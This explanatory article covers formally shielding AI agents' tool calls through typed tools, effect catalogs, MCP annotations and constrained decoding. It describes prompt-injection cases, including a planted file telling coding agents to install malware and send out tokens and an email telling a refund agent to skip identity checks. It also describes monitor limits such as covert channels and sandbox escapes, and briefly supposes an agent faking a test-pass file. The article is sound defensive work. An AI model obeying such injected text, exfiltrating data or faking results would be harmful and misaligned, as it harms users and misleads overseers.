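# Restricting the environment so that AI agents' tool use can be formally shielded

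## Why free-form agent actions are hard to shield, and what restricting the environment changes

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act on other software. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as a customer database or a command line, and runs whatever tool call the model writes. It then adds the tool's output to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step, and repeats the loop. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) divides such agents into general-purpose agents, which take on open-ended tasks with tools like file editing, command execution and internet access, and domain-specific agents, which have a fixed job and only the tools for that job.

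Shielding is a method from hardware and control system design for holding an untrusted component to a safety rule. A shield is a program between the agent and its environment that permits only actions after which the system can still keep the rule. The shield needs a description of each action's effects in advance, and no such description is available if the agent can run arbitrary commands. Restricting the environment means rebuilding the agent's tools until their effects are known.

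Suppose a company's refund assistant can check a customer's identity, issue a refund of $50, $100, $150 or $200, and send an email. It must check identity before it refunds anything, and refunds may not exceed $200 per customer per day. The company's billing system may also add one automatic $50 refund at any time. This refund counts towards the $200 limit but needs no identity check.

### How an agent comes to do harm

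An agent can break a rule simply by making a mistake. Hong and colleagues describe an airline agent in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, that can cancel a flight the customer has already flown. The rule against this was in the agent's prompt, but no code enforced it. The refund assistant could similarly lose track of a $150 refund it issued early in a long conversation and issue another.

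The other route is prompt injection, in which text in a document or tool result steers the agent as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone enters commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

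Attackers already plant instructions in text that agents read. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports a case from the security firm Forever Security, which found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for coding agents to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before any real damage and reproduced the behaviour with both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. This is the vendor's own account, but the method it describes is ordinary prompt injection. Criminals aren't the only source of such text. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the cloud provider had been sending agents prompts that sought local data as part of its anti-abuse measures, and has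 said it will stop.

For the refund assistant, an injection could be one sentence in a customer's email: a supervisor has approved $200, skip the identity check.

### What a shield needs

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) started from hardware designs too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain complex code for handling sensors, rush hours and weather, but it must always follow a few rules, including that both roads never have green at once and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Bloem and colleagues generate a small circuit, called a shield, from those rules alone and attach it to the controller's output. The shield changes the output only when a rule requires it, and then as little as possible. An engineer can therefore certify the crossing by certifying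 the shield, without examining the controller.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended this to software that learns by trial and error, and added a model of the environment so that the shield could look ahead. One example is a hot-water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds. A valve opened at 94 litres can therefore bring the tank to 100 before it is allowed to close, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

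Four ingredients go into such a shield:

- A set of actions that is finite, or that a finite description covers. The refund assistant has one identity check, four refund amounts and an email. The number of possible emails has no limit, but one entry covers them all if no email changes anything the two rules mention.
- Action semantics, a statement of what an action changes, given the state in which the agent takes it. If a customer has received $50 today, a $100 refund brings the total to $150.
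- A state that the shield can observe. Here it consists of whether the assistant has checked identity, how much the customer has received today, and whether the automatic refund has already happened. Within the limit that makes at most twenty combinations per customer.
- A safety property, which is a rule whose every violation shows up at some finite point.

Let *P* be the set of permitted runs, where each run is an endless sequence of actions. *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* begins with a finite sequence of actions that no permitted run begins with. "Never refund more than $200 a day" is a safety property because no later action can undo a violation. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives a rule that is not a safety property: every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. However late the confirmation is, it may still arrive, so a gate that acts before each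 payment cannot enforce the rule without also blocking payments that would have been confirmed.

A shield has to look ahead for refunds as well as for water. Suppose a simple checker adds up the day's refunds and approves any new one that keeps the total at or below $200. At noon it approves a $200 refund. At three the billing system adds a $50 refund, bringing the total to $250, and refusing later requests can't lower it. Refusal is always a safe default in Ray's model because only the agent's own actions count, but this is no longer true once something else can act. The shield therefore has to refuse the $200 refund at noon. Alshiekh and colleagues identify actions that must be refused by treating the environment as an opponent that may make any move allowed by the environment model.

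Shielding still requires the same inputs, including a model that somebody has to supply. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workflow in which software computes the shield offline from a symbolic model and a safety property, then applies the shield while the agent runs.

### Why a shell command supplies none of this

If the refund assistant instead reaches the billing system through a shell, a text interface for running programs, its action is a string such as `python3 adjust.py`.

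A finite grammar can describe the commands an agent writes, but it classifies them by form, and commands of the same form can do entirely different things. The same command can even have different effects at different times. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential server inventory into the report file, and then runs the identical upload command again. A monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second, but it cannot distinguish them by the text of the command.

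So the effect of a command depends on a very large state, which includes the contents of every file it might read, the machine's settings, other running programs, and any servers it connects to. Even with a full view of that state, no method can predict in general what an arbitrary program will do. The safety property counts refunds, but it has nothing to count here because the text of `python3 adjust.py` doesn't reveal how many refunds the command will issue, if any. Filters for forbidden words or paths don't solve this problem. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, call such pattern rules coarse-grained and point out that an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it away in another.

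Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, is a serious counterexample because it shields agents that still use the shell. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests the command makes to the operating system, and translates these into a short list of abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". It lets the changes through only if a policy permits those actions. On two benchmarks for coding agents, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one and 5.0% on the other. For agents whose work consists of files and network traffic, a command's effects can therefore be learned by observing it, without redesigning the tools.

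Tether would not solve the refund assistant's problem. According to Sistla and colleagues, it cannot follow interactions with untraced outside state, such as database queries, in detail and can only block them at the boundary. A refund changes the billing system's database, but from the assistant's machine, a $50 refund and a $200 refund are both just data sent to the same server. To tell them apart, someone has to state what the request means to the billing system, which amounts to describing a tool.

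### Changing what the outputs can do

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and restrict what its outputs can do. The builder removes open-ended tools, such as a shell, whose argument is itself a program, and a raw SQL console, which accepts any database command. The assistant instead gets typed tools, each of which performs one declared operation and accepts only arguments of declared kinds. For example, a refund tool takes a customer number and one of four amounts. The model can still write anything, including a shell command, but only a valid tool call has any effect.

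This differs from the two more common defences, which work on the agent by training the model to behave better or by having a second language model judge its inputs or proposed actions. Both help. Hong and colleagues found that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-Bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Newer models have since overtaken both of these and may well do better again. But a company that could lose a patient database in a single incident needs to know whether an action can happen at all, and a lower violation rate doesn't establish that. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish making an agent more reliable from guaranteeing that the system is safe. Injected text can also steer a judging model, just as it can steer the model being judged. David C advises putting more effort into deterministic safeguards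 that constrain what the system can do, and less into keeping bad text away from the model.

Hong and colleagues examined the requirements in three benchmarks for domain-specific agents and judged that deterministic checks could enforce 74% of them, nearly all with simple checks. These benchmarks are a favourable case because their agents have a fixed job and written rules. When the same group reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks, they found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Ray gives "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" as an example of a rule that is hard to enforce with such checks. A program can check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal information takes judgement, which will sometimes be wrong. Training and judging models still have a role in enforcing such rules.

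Restricting the environment does not stop prompt injection from working on the model. Odersky and colleagues assume the model may be cooperating fully with an attacker, and they aim only to keep hostile text from causing forbidden actions. A customer with a confirmed identity might still use a persuasive, fraudulent email to get $100 out of the refund assistant without breaking either rule. The company would need another rule to prevent this.

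### Mediation and the tool catalog

Any guarantee of this kind rests on two conditions. One is mediation, which means that every effect of the agent on the world passes through the checking layer. Odersky and colleagues require a version of this that they call "capability completeness", in which the agent can affect the world only through explicitly granted rights. Mediation can fail through ordinary development choices. For example, a developer might leave a database password in a file the agent can read, or add a second tool for convenience that can call the billing system directly. The shield still correctly checks the calls it receives, but the agent can bypass it.

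The other condition is a correct tool catalog, the table that maps each tool call to the resources it touches and the effects it has. *Soteria* (2026) formalizes part of this. Each tool has a contract, which consists of a condition on its inputs and a condition relating inputs to outputs, and each call may move the environment to a new state. The contract alone is not enough to enforce a daily limit, because the catalog must also record how each call changes the running total. The catalog must also match the actual system. It could be wrong if the refund tool retries after a timeout and pays twice, or if the finance department has a script that reads incoming mail and issues any refund a colleague asks for. With that script running, "send an email" has an effect on refunds that its catalog entry omits.

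These conditions also determine the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the refund assistant, it includes the shield, the catalog, the code behind each tool, the identity service and the record of the day's refunds. The method's main attraction is that the trusted base excludes the language model. The base can still have many parts. For Tether, Sistla and colleagues list the operating-system kernel, the tracing layer, the file-system overlay, the network proxy, the code that infers actions, and the proof checker with its compiler.

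In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's guarantee depends on a model of the environment, here the catalog, that allows for everything the real environment can do. The model may be crude and include moves that never occur, but the shield then forbids more than it needs to. If the environment does something the model excludes, the shield still counts as correct, whatever happens next. Suppose the billing system can add two automatic refunds in a day, but the catalog allows for only one. The shield lets the assistant refund $150, the billing system adds $100, and the customer has $250, even though every component except the catalog worked as designed.

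## Describing every tool's effects and splitting up open-ended tools

A tool catalog must cover everything the safety rules mention, so a builder decides the rules before describing the tools. Doshi and colleagues derive the rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields for finding hazards in how parts of a system interact. They list everyone the agent affects, write down what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. Then they identify the behaviour that could cause each loss and write a requirement to prevent it.

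Doshi and colleagues' example agent resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. The user values privacy, so the loss to prevent is a leak of private information, and the requirement is that notification emails leave such information out. That requirement is too vague for a program to check, so they make it more precise. An event's details are private from anyone not attending it, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient.

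The rule determines what the catalog must record. The entry for listing events must specify who may see each piece of output, and the entry for sending email must specify who receives the email. Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a logic-based language whose analyser searches every run up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found none up to that length when they were included. This only tests the model, so the real agent can still leak a private event if the real listing tool labels it as public.

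### What an entry contains

The refund tool's entry could look like this:

| Field | `refund(customer, amount)` |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The customer exists; the amount is $50, $100, $150 or $200 |
| Reads | The customer's payment details |
| Writes | The payment ledger; the customer's refund total for the day |
| Effects | If the payment succeeds, the total rises by the amount. If the bank declines it, nothing changes. After a timeout, either may be true |
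| Discloses | Payment details and amount to the payment processor; a receipt to the customer |
| Other writers | The billing system, with one automatic $50 refund a day; other running copies of the assistant |

The precondition deliberately omits the identity check and the $200 limit. Those are company rules, whereas the catalog describes what the tool does, and the billing system would pay an unidentified customer or a fifth refund. If the builder listed "identity checked" as a precondition and no code enforced it, the shield would treat a refund without a check as impossible and would not block it.

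*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a formal way to add a rule to a tool. Let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) be true when input *i* can take the system from state *s* to state *s′*. Adding a precondition *Pre* restricts the tool to transitions where *Pre*(*i*, *s*) and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) are both true. The restricted tool can do nothing that the original couldn't, so it keeps the original's safety properties. The tool's code doesn't change, though, so something has to check *Pre* before every call.

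It helps to record how firmly each condition is enforced. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes conditions that are only stated in the prompt, such as "Check identity first", which the model may ignore, from conditions that code checks and conditions that the model has no means of violating. For example, the assistant can't delete a customer if none of its tools does so.

Contracts of this kind come from program verification, where {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if *P* holds before *C* runs, *Q* holds afterwards. In *ToolGate* (2026), the contract for a tool that lists files has a *P* requiring that the current directory exists and a *Q* requiring that the result is that directory's listing. The recorded state gains the listing and otherwise stays the same. Every catalog entry must likewise specify that nothing outside its "writes" and "discloses" fields changes or leaks. Otherwise,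 a refund tool could satisfy "the total rises by $100" and also close the customer's account.

The timeout line matters because the caller may never learn whether the call took effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes the risks of each response to an unconfirmed payment: repeating it may pay twice, carrying on as if it succeeded may leave it unpaid, and reversing it may return money that never moved. A conservative shield counts an unconfirmed refund towards the limit until the ledger shows whether it was paid. The builder can add a tool that looks up a refund's status, or give each refund an identifier so that the billing system pays it only once even if the request is repeated.

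"Other writers" also covers simultaneous calls. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Either booking alone fits the budget, but together they exceed it, and the flight is non-refundable. Two copies of the refund assistant could likewise both read a total of zero and pay $150 each. To prevent this, the shield has to add each refund to the total on approval, before the payment goes through.

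### Splitting SQL and shell tools

A tool can declare all its arguments and still be open-ended. Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The *Tools* (2026) part of its specification includes an example, `execute_sql`, that takes two strings, a region and a query, and the query can be any database command.

To split such a tool, the builder collects the queries the job needs from staff records or trial runs, and groups those that do the same thing. Each group becomes a tool whose SQL is fixed apart from a few values. The refund assistant might need `find_customer(email)`, `refunds_today(customer)` and `refund(customer, amount)`. The builder then removes the raw query tool and gives each new tool a database account with only the rights it uses. If the assistant later needs a query that no tool provides, it can't run that query until someone adds a tool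 for it.

A builder may instead keep the original tool and recognise certain arguments as narrower operations. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) does this with a registry that rates tool calls by how reversible they are. Each tool starts with a rating for its broadest effect, and a rule can relax that rating only for a precisely defined form of call. Unrecognised calls get the most cautious rating. The rules can't rely on the absence of alarming words, because a query that starts with `SELECT` looks like a read but can call a stored function that deletes rows.

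One tool call often has several effects. A refund moves money, raises the daily total and sends a receipt. The shield has to apply all three effects to its state and test each against every rule. An optional argument can add another effect. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, an AI assistant proposed the lowest-risk rating for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that saves the output to a file.

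The same process turns a coding agent's shell into separate tools for reading a file, editing a file and running the tests. The builder also has to check what these tools can do together. Tests are programs, so an agent that can edit a test file and then run the tests can run any code, just as it could with a shell.

### Choosing the grain

Two calls can share an entry if they have the same effect on everything the rules track. If the catalog had a single entry for all refunds, with the effect "the total rises by up to $200", the shield would have to count every refund as $200. Adding the automatic $50 refund, whether already paid or still to come, would always exceed the limit, so the shield would refuse every refund, even one for $50. With a separate effect for each amount, it can allow up to $150. Separate entries for emails with different subject lines would not change any of the shield's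 decisions, and somebody would have to keep them correct.

A very coarse catalog can still be useful. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg in which a tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs an action that an attacker must not be able to trigger. The agent avoids combining the two. Someone still has to label every tool and data source, but with only two labels this is quick. The refund assistant could not work under this scheme, because reading customers' emails is red and paying refunds is blue.

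The right level of detail for the catalog also depends on the rules. If a rule prohibited sending one customer's details to another, the single entry for emails would no longer be enough, because the catalog would have to record each email's recipient and whose data it contains.

If a builder is unsure which effects a tool has, declaring too many is safer than declaring too few. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) therefore requires only that the actual effects be a subset of the declared ones.

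### Work that cannot be split

Some tasks can't be usefully broken down into a list of operations. For example, if the company wants an agent to analyse a year of refunds, nobody can predict which scripts it will write. The builder can give the agent a disposable, isolated workspace with copies of the necessary files, where it may run anything. Results can leave the workspace only through a typed export tool, and the builder deletes the workspace when the job ends.

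This replaces thousands of unknown command effects with one crude description. Let *w* be the contents of the workspace and *o* the state of everything outside it. A command takes (*w*, *o*) to (*w′*, *o*), where *w′* may be anything. The shield doesn't need a model of each command, because no command changes *o*. Tether, by contrast, has to infer what each command did.

The drawback is that the shield can't enforce rules about what happens inside. For example, it can't ensure that the agent runs a test before exporting, because a script could write a file containing "all tests passed" without running any. If the test matters, a separate program has to run it on the exported result.

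The shield must also treat any exported file as containing everything that went into the workspace. A table of monthly totals could encode customers' names in the last digits of its figures. The builder can leave the names out of the workspace, send exports only to people who are allowed to see all the inputs, or restrict what the export tool accepts. For example, a tool that accepts only twelve rounded numbers leaks far less than one that accepts any spreadsheet.

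The effect of an export also depends on what receives it. A code patch is only text, but if a build server runs it automatically, an agent can use the export tool to run any program on that server. The tool's entry has to state this, or the export has to go to a review queue that executes nothing.

For the crude description to be true, the isolation layer must guarantee several things:

- Commands cannot write to shared folders, contact other programs or use the network. This includes downloads, since the address in a download request can carry data out. The builder has to supply software packages in advance or provide a typed tool for fetching them.
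- The workspace contains no password or token that works outside it.
- The export tool sends exactly the bytes that the shield approved, with no chance for a background script to swap the file after the check.
- Nothing from the workspace survives its deletion in a place where another program might run it.

These guarantees depend on the isolation layer, so it is part of the trusted base. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) includes the host system or sandbox in the trusted base of PORTICO, its monitor for coding agents. PORTICO's guarantees don't cover sandbox escapes or covert channels, which are indirect ways of sending data, such as varying the timing of a permitted action.

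### How a catalog goes wrong

PORTICO's guarantees also assume that the catalog maps each call correctly to its resource and effect. Whoever writes the catalog often has only the tool's own description to work from, and that may be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions with code for tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It illustrates the problem with a weather tool that also stores the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The tool's developer might consider these effects harmless, but a catalog based on the description would omit them.

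Shi and colleagues examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers and found inconsistencies between description and code in 9.93% of the tools, with at least one such tool on 35% of the servers. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code did, which wastes an agent's time but seldom endangers anyone. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 2.5% of all the tools. A language model made these judgements, and it judged only servers written in Python. When the researchers checked its results by hand, they found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 missed cases among 200 cleared ones. Since the model cleared many more tools than it flagged, the true number of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat higher than reported.

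Reading a tool's code doesn't always reveal all its effects either. A database trigger is a command stored in the database that runs whenever certain data changes. If the finance department creates one that adds a $20 goodwill credit to the customer's balance after every refund, the refund tool has a new effect even though its code hasn't changed.

A tool's code can also change. MCP lets a server alter its list of tools over time, and the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its name, arguments or description. For its own tools, a company can tie each catalog entry to a version of the code and have the shield block calls to any other version, but it usually can't confirm which version of a remote tool is running.

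### What MCP's annotations declare

A blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains the four hints MCP provides for describing a tool's effects. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open world of outside parties. If a server omits them, the client is supposed to assume that the tool makes changes that may be destructive, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and interacts with outside parties.

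Four yes-or-no annotations can't replace a catalog entry. The refund tool writes data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. Under the coding guide in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), payments also count as destructive. Accurate annotations for the refund tool would therefore match the defaults for a tool with no annotations, and would also fit a shell. They leave out the refund's amount, its recipient and the running total.

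Many servers don't provide even these. Trofimov and Novikov collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers in July 2026. They found at least one hint on 74% of the tools, but one publisher supplied 45% of the collection and always filled in all four hints. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no hints. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful destructiveness hint, because that hint doesn't apply to tools marked as read-only.

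The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server writes its own annotations and can label itself read-only but still delete files. During the original discussion, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use an annotation it can't trust. The project's answer is that annotations can inform decisions such as when to show a confirmation box, but guarantees must come from the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. The documentation for its C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and rules out basing any decision about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

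The protocol's July 2026 revision left this unchanged, judging by Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A working group is considering six proposals for new annotations, and Doshi and colleagues would make labels mandatory. Richer labels would save catalog authors work, but even mandatory labels can be false. Doshi and colleagues expect a company to be able to trust labels on its own tools, but expect tools from an open market to need certification or some check against the code. Even a trusted server can have an outdated description, so the builder should test its entries too.

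### Testing declared effects against observed ones

The basic test runs a tool on a copy of the system. The tester records the state before and after a call and lists every difference, along with any network traffic. Each difference must appear in the catalog entry. For the refund tool, the tester tries all four amounts, a declined payment, a timeout, a repeated request and two simultaneous calls. The database copy must include the real triggers, or the test will miss the goodwill credit.

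A test can detect changes only in the parts of the state it compares. Waghmare and Sufi ran tools for Git, which tracks versions of files, and SQLite, a small database, and defined in advance which parts of the state they would compare. When they created a SQLite table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, SQLite left behind an internal table for keeping count. Comparing only the user tables would have shown no difference.

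Their study also shows that a catalog can pass many tests without being shown to be accurate. All 738 checks of their classification rules gave the expected result, but the researchers had derived the expected results from those same rules. As they acknowledge, the checks show only that the software applies the rules as written. Finding out whether the rules match real tools requires running the tools, and their first direct checks of this kind consisted of nine observations.

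Because writing entries by hand is slow, *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to draft them from documentation and records of the state before and after each call. It then uses the drafts to decide which tools an agent should see at each step. On a benchmark with 100 synthetic tools, agents completed 98% of tasks with the drafted entries and 99% with correct ones. This is good evidence that the drafts are useful, but a shield needs more complete ones. Most of the records came from successful runs, and an effect that appears only after a failure would be missing from both the records and the draft.

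Instructions in the material it reads can also mislead a drafting model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform hazard analysis, and one hazard it identifies is a tampered description that steers the analysis. The guide in *When Neither Side Confirms* has raters treat source code as untrusted data and ignore any instructions inside it. That is sensible, but a model may not do this reliably. A person should approve each drafted entry, which should then go through the before-and-after test.

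Testing can't prove that a tool has no undeclared effects, however many times it is run. For code that the company owns, static analysis can go further by examining the program without running it. Metere proposes computing a set of effects guaranteed to include every effect a script could have, then checking that all of them are declared. If the analyser can't determine what a line does, it has to treat the line as if it could do anything. Metere suggests building on existing analysers such as Semgrep and CodeQL, but these are mainly bug finders and can miss effects, so a clean report from them doesn't prove that every effect is declared.

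The comparison should continue after deployment. Each night, a program can total each customer's refunds in the billing ledger and compare the result with the total the shield calculated from the catalog. If a customer received $170 and the shield calculated $150, some effect is missing from the catalog, and the company can suspend the refund tool until someone finds it.

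## Typed tool schemas and constrained decoding: what well-formed calls guarantee

A catalog entry describes a tool for the shield and the people who maintain it. The model needs its own description of the tool, and most harnesses write this in JSON Schema. JSON is a text format for data with named fields, and JSON Schema is a language for stating which fields a piece of JSON must contain and what values they may take. Suppose the company now ties refunds to orders, so the refund tool takes an order number and an amount. Its schema could look like this:

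```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
      "amount": {"type": "integer", "enum": [50, 100, 150, 200]}
    },
    "required": ["order", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The order number is a string of four digits, the amount is one of four whole numbers, and a call must contain both fields and no others. On its own, the schema is only text in the model's context, so the model can still write `"amount": 75` or add an extra field. Constrained decoding prevents this by masking next-token choices so that the output must fit a grammar.

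### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks a token. A constrained-decoding engine changes the probabilities before the software picks.

The engine first turns the schema into a grammar and compiles the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with rules for which characters lead from one state to another. After `"amount": `, the automaton accepts only 5, 1 or 2. After a 1 it accepts 0 or 5, because the amount could be 100 or 150. The refund schema needs only a finite number of states. A schema that refers to itself, such as one for comments whose replies are also comments, also needs a stack to keep track of open brackets.

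While the model writes, the engine repeats four steps:

1. It finds every token that could still lead to a complete, valid call.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It lets the software pick a token, and moves the automaton to the matching state.

Suppose that after `"amount": ` the model assigns probability 0.6 to 75, 0.3 to 50 and 0.1 to 100. The mask removes 75, so *Z* is 0.4, and the probabilities of 50 and 100 rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The model can't end its output until the call is complete.

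Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so engines do much of the testing in advance. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), the XGrammar engine separates tokens whose validity depends on context from those whose validity doesn't, and precomputes masks.

### What a well-formed call leaves open

A company might want four different guarantees about a call:

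| Guarantee | For the refund tool | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| The call parses | The text is complete JSON | A grammar |
| Its types fit | Four digits; one of four amounts | The schema |
| Its values fit the current state | The order belongs to this customer, and the refund keeps within the daily limit | Access to the order database and the day's refunds |
| It is the right action | The customer is owed $100 for a broken kettle | Judgement about the case |

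Constrained decoding guarantees that a call parses and that its arguments have the right types. Both guarantees are syntactic, since they depend only on the text of the call. The other two are semantic, because they depend on what the text refers to and what is true when the tool runs.

Even for this small tool, well-formed calls far outnumber correct ones. With 10,000 possible four-digit order numbers and four amounts, there are 40,000 well-formed calls. If the customer has three orders, only 12 of those calls concern that customer. A static schema can't restrict the agent to those 12, because the same schema serves every customer. If the automatic $50 refund is still to come, the daily limit also rules out $200, which leaves nine calls. At most one of the nine is right, and none is right if the customer has no valid complaint.

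After the identity check, the harness could write a new schema that lists only this customer's three orders. Capability handles would also exclude other customers' orders, because the agent would have no way to name them. In both cases a program has to look up the orders first, and the list may be out of date by the time the refund goes through.

Experiments on tool calling show the same gap. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard compares a model's calls with the expected function and arguments. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested four model families on this benchmark with and without a schema constraint. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. Constraints help models that break the format. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*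 (2026) gives examples in which a model wrote prose instead of a call or invented a tool name, and constraining the output recovered the correct call. Some errors remained, such as a location that fitted the schema but didn't match the expected "Mariposa, CA".

A badly designed constraint can also rule out the right answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that if the grammar requires one of ten tool names, the model can't respond without calling a tool. The refund assistant needs a valid way to decline or to hand the case to a colleague. Otherwise, a customer who only says thank you could trigger a tool call.

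### Whether engines enforce the whole schema

JSON Schema has many features, and engines differ in how many they support. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests six engines on 9,558 real schemas and distinguishes three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if the outputs it produces in tests comply with the schema. True coverage requires that the engine permit every compliant output and no others, which tests can't establish because there are infinitely many possible outputs.

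The best engine in their study supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The closed engines from OpenAI and Google accepted the fewest, but their outputs nearly always complied with the schemas they did accept. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still support only part of JSON Schema, and that none handled a 369-field schema for company filings. The refund schema is far simpler, but an engine may not enforce every rule even in a schema it accepts. An ordinary validator can check the finished call with little computation.

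Speed is less of a concern. On function-calling schemas, Geng and colleagues measured 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30.3 with the Outlines engine, and 6.4 with the Guidance engine. Outlines also took about 3.5 seconds to compile the schema. Guidance can be faster than unconstrained generation because it skips the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the field name `"amount"`. XGrammar's developers report almost no slowdown in some end-to-end settings, according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*.

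### How masking distorts the model's choice

A mask removes tokens that can't lead to a valid call, but it doesn't account for how likely a valid call is after each remaining token. Suppose a customer is owed $75, and the model can start a refund (token A) or hand the case to staff (token B). It assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. After A, it would write 75, which the schema forbids, 99% of the time and a permitted amount 1% of the time. After B, it would always write a valid call.

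Both tokens can lead to a valid call, so the mask allows both and A keeps its probability of 0.9. Once the model samples A, the mask blocks 75 and the model has to generate another amount. The refund is therefore for the wrong amount 90% of the time.

Now suppose the model writes freely and the harness keeps only valid calls. The probability that the model chooses A and produces a valid call is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. For B, it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A therefore accounts for 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, of the valid calls. The model hands the case to staff in the other 92%, whereas with masking it usually pays out.

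Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to remove this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. If *P*(*w*) is the model's probability for a complete output *w*, grammar-aligned decoding samples each valid *w* with a probability proportional to *P*(*w*), and never samples an invalid one. To do this one token at a time, the engine has to multiply each token's probability by *c*, the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued from that token without constraints. In the refund example, *c* is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Masking amounts to replacing every *c* above zero with 1.

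Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that accepted only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. Only 30% of the constrained outputs ended in 1, because any output that started with 0 had to be 00000.

Calculating *c* exactly is infeasible because it would mean adding up every possible continuation. ASAp, the algorithm Park and colleagues propose, starts as ordinary masking and samples repeatedly. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimate of *c*. With enough samples the estimates approach the true values, but a tool call normally needs one answer quickly. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, instead train a small model in advance to estimate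 *c* from the parser's state. In their tests on SQL and logical expressions, ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking, while their method took at most 1.25 times as long and came much closer to the correct distribution.

Rejection sampling is simpler. The harness lets the model write freely, discards invalid calls and tries again. Park and colleagues note that this gives exactly the right distribution but is impractically slow if valid outputs are rare. In the refund example it would take about nine attempts on average, and far fewer for a model that rarely breaks the format. A builder who sees many attempts to refund $75 should probably also reconsider the four allowed amounts.

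### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

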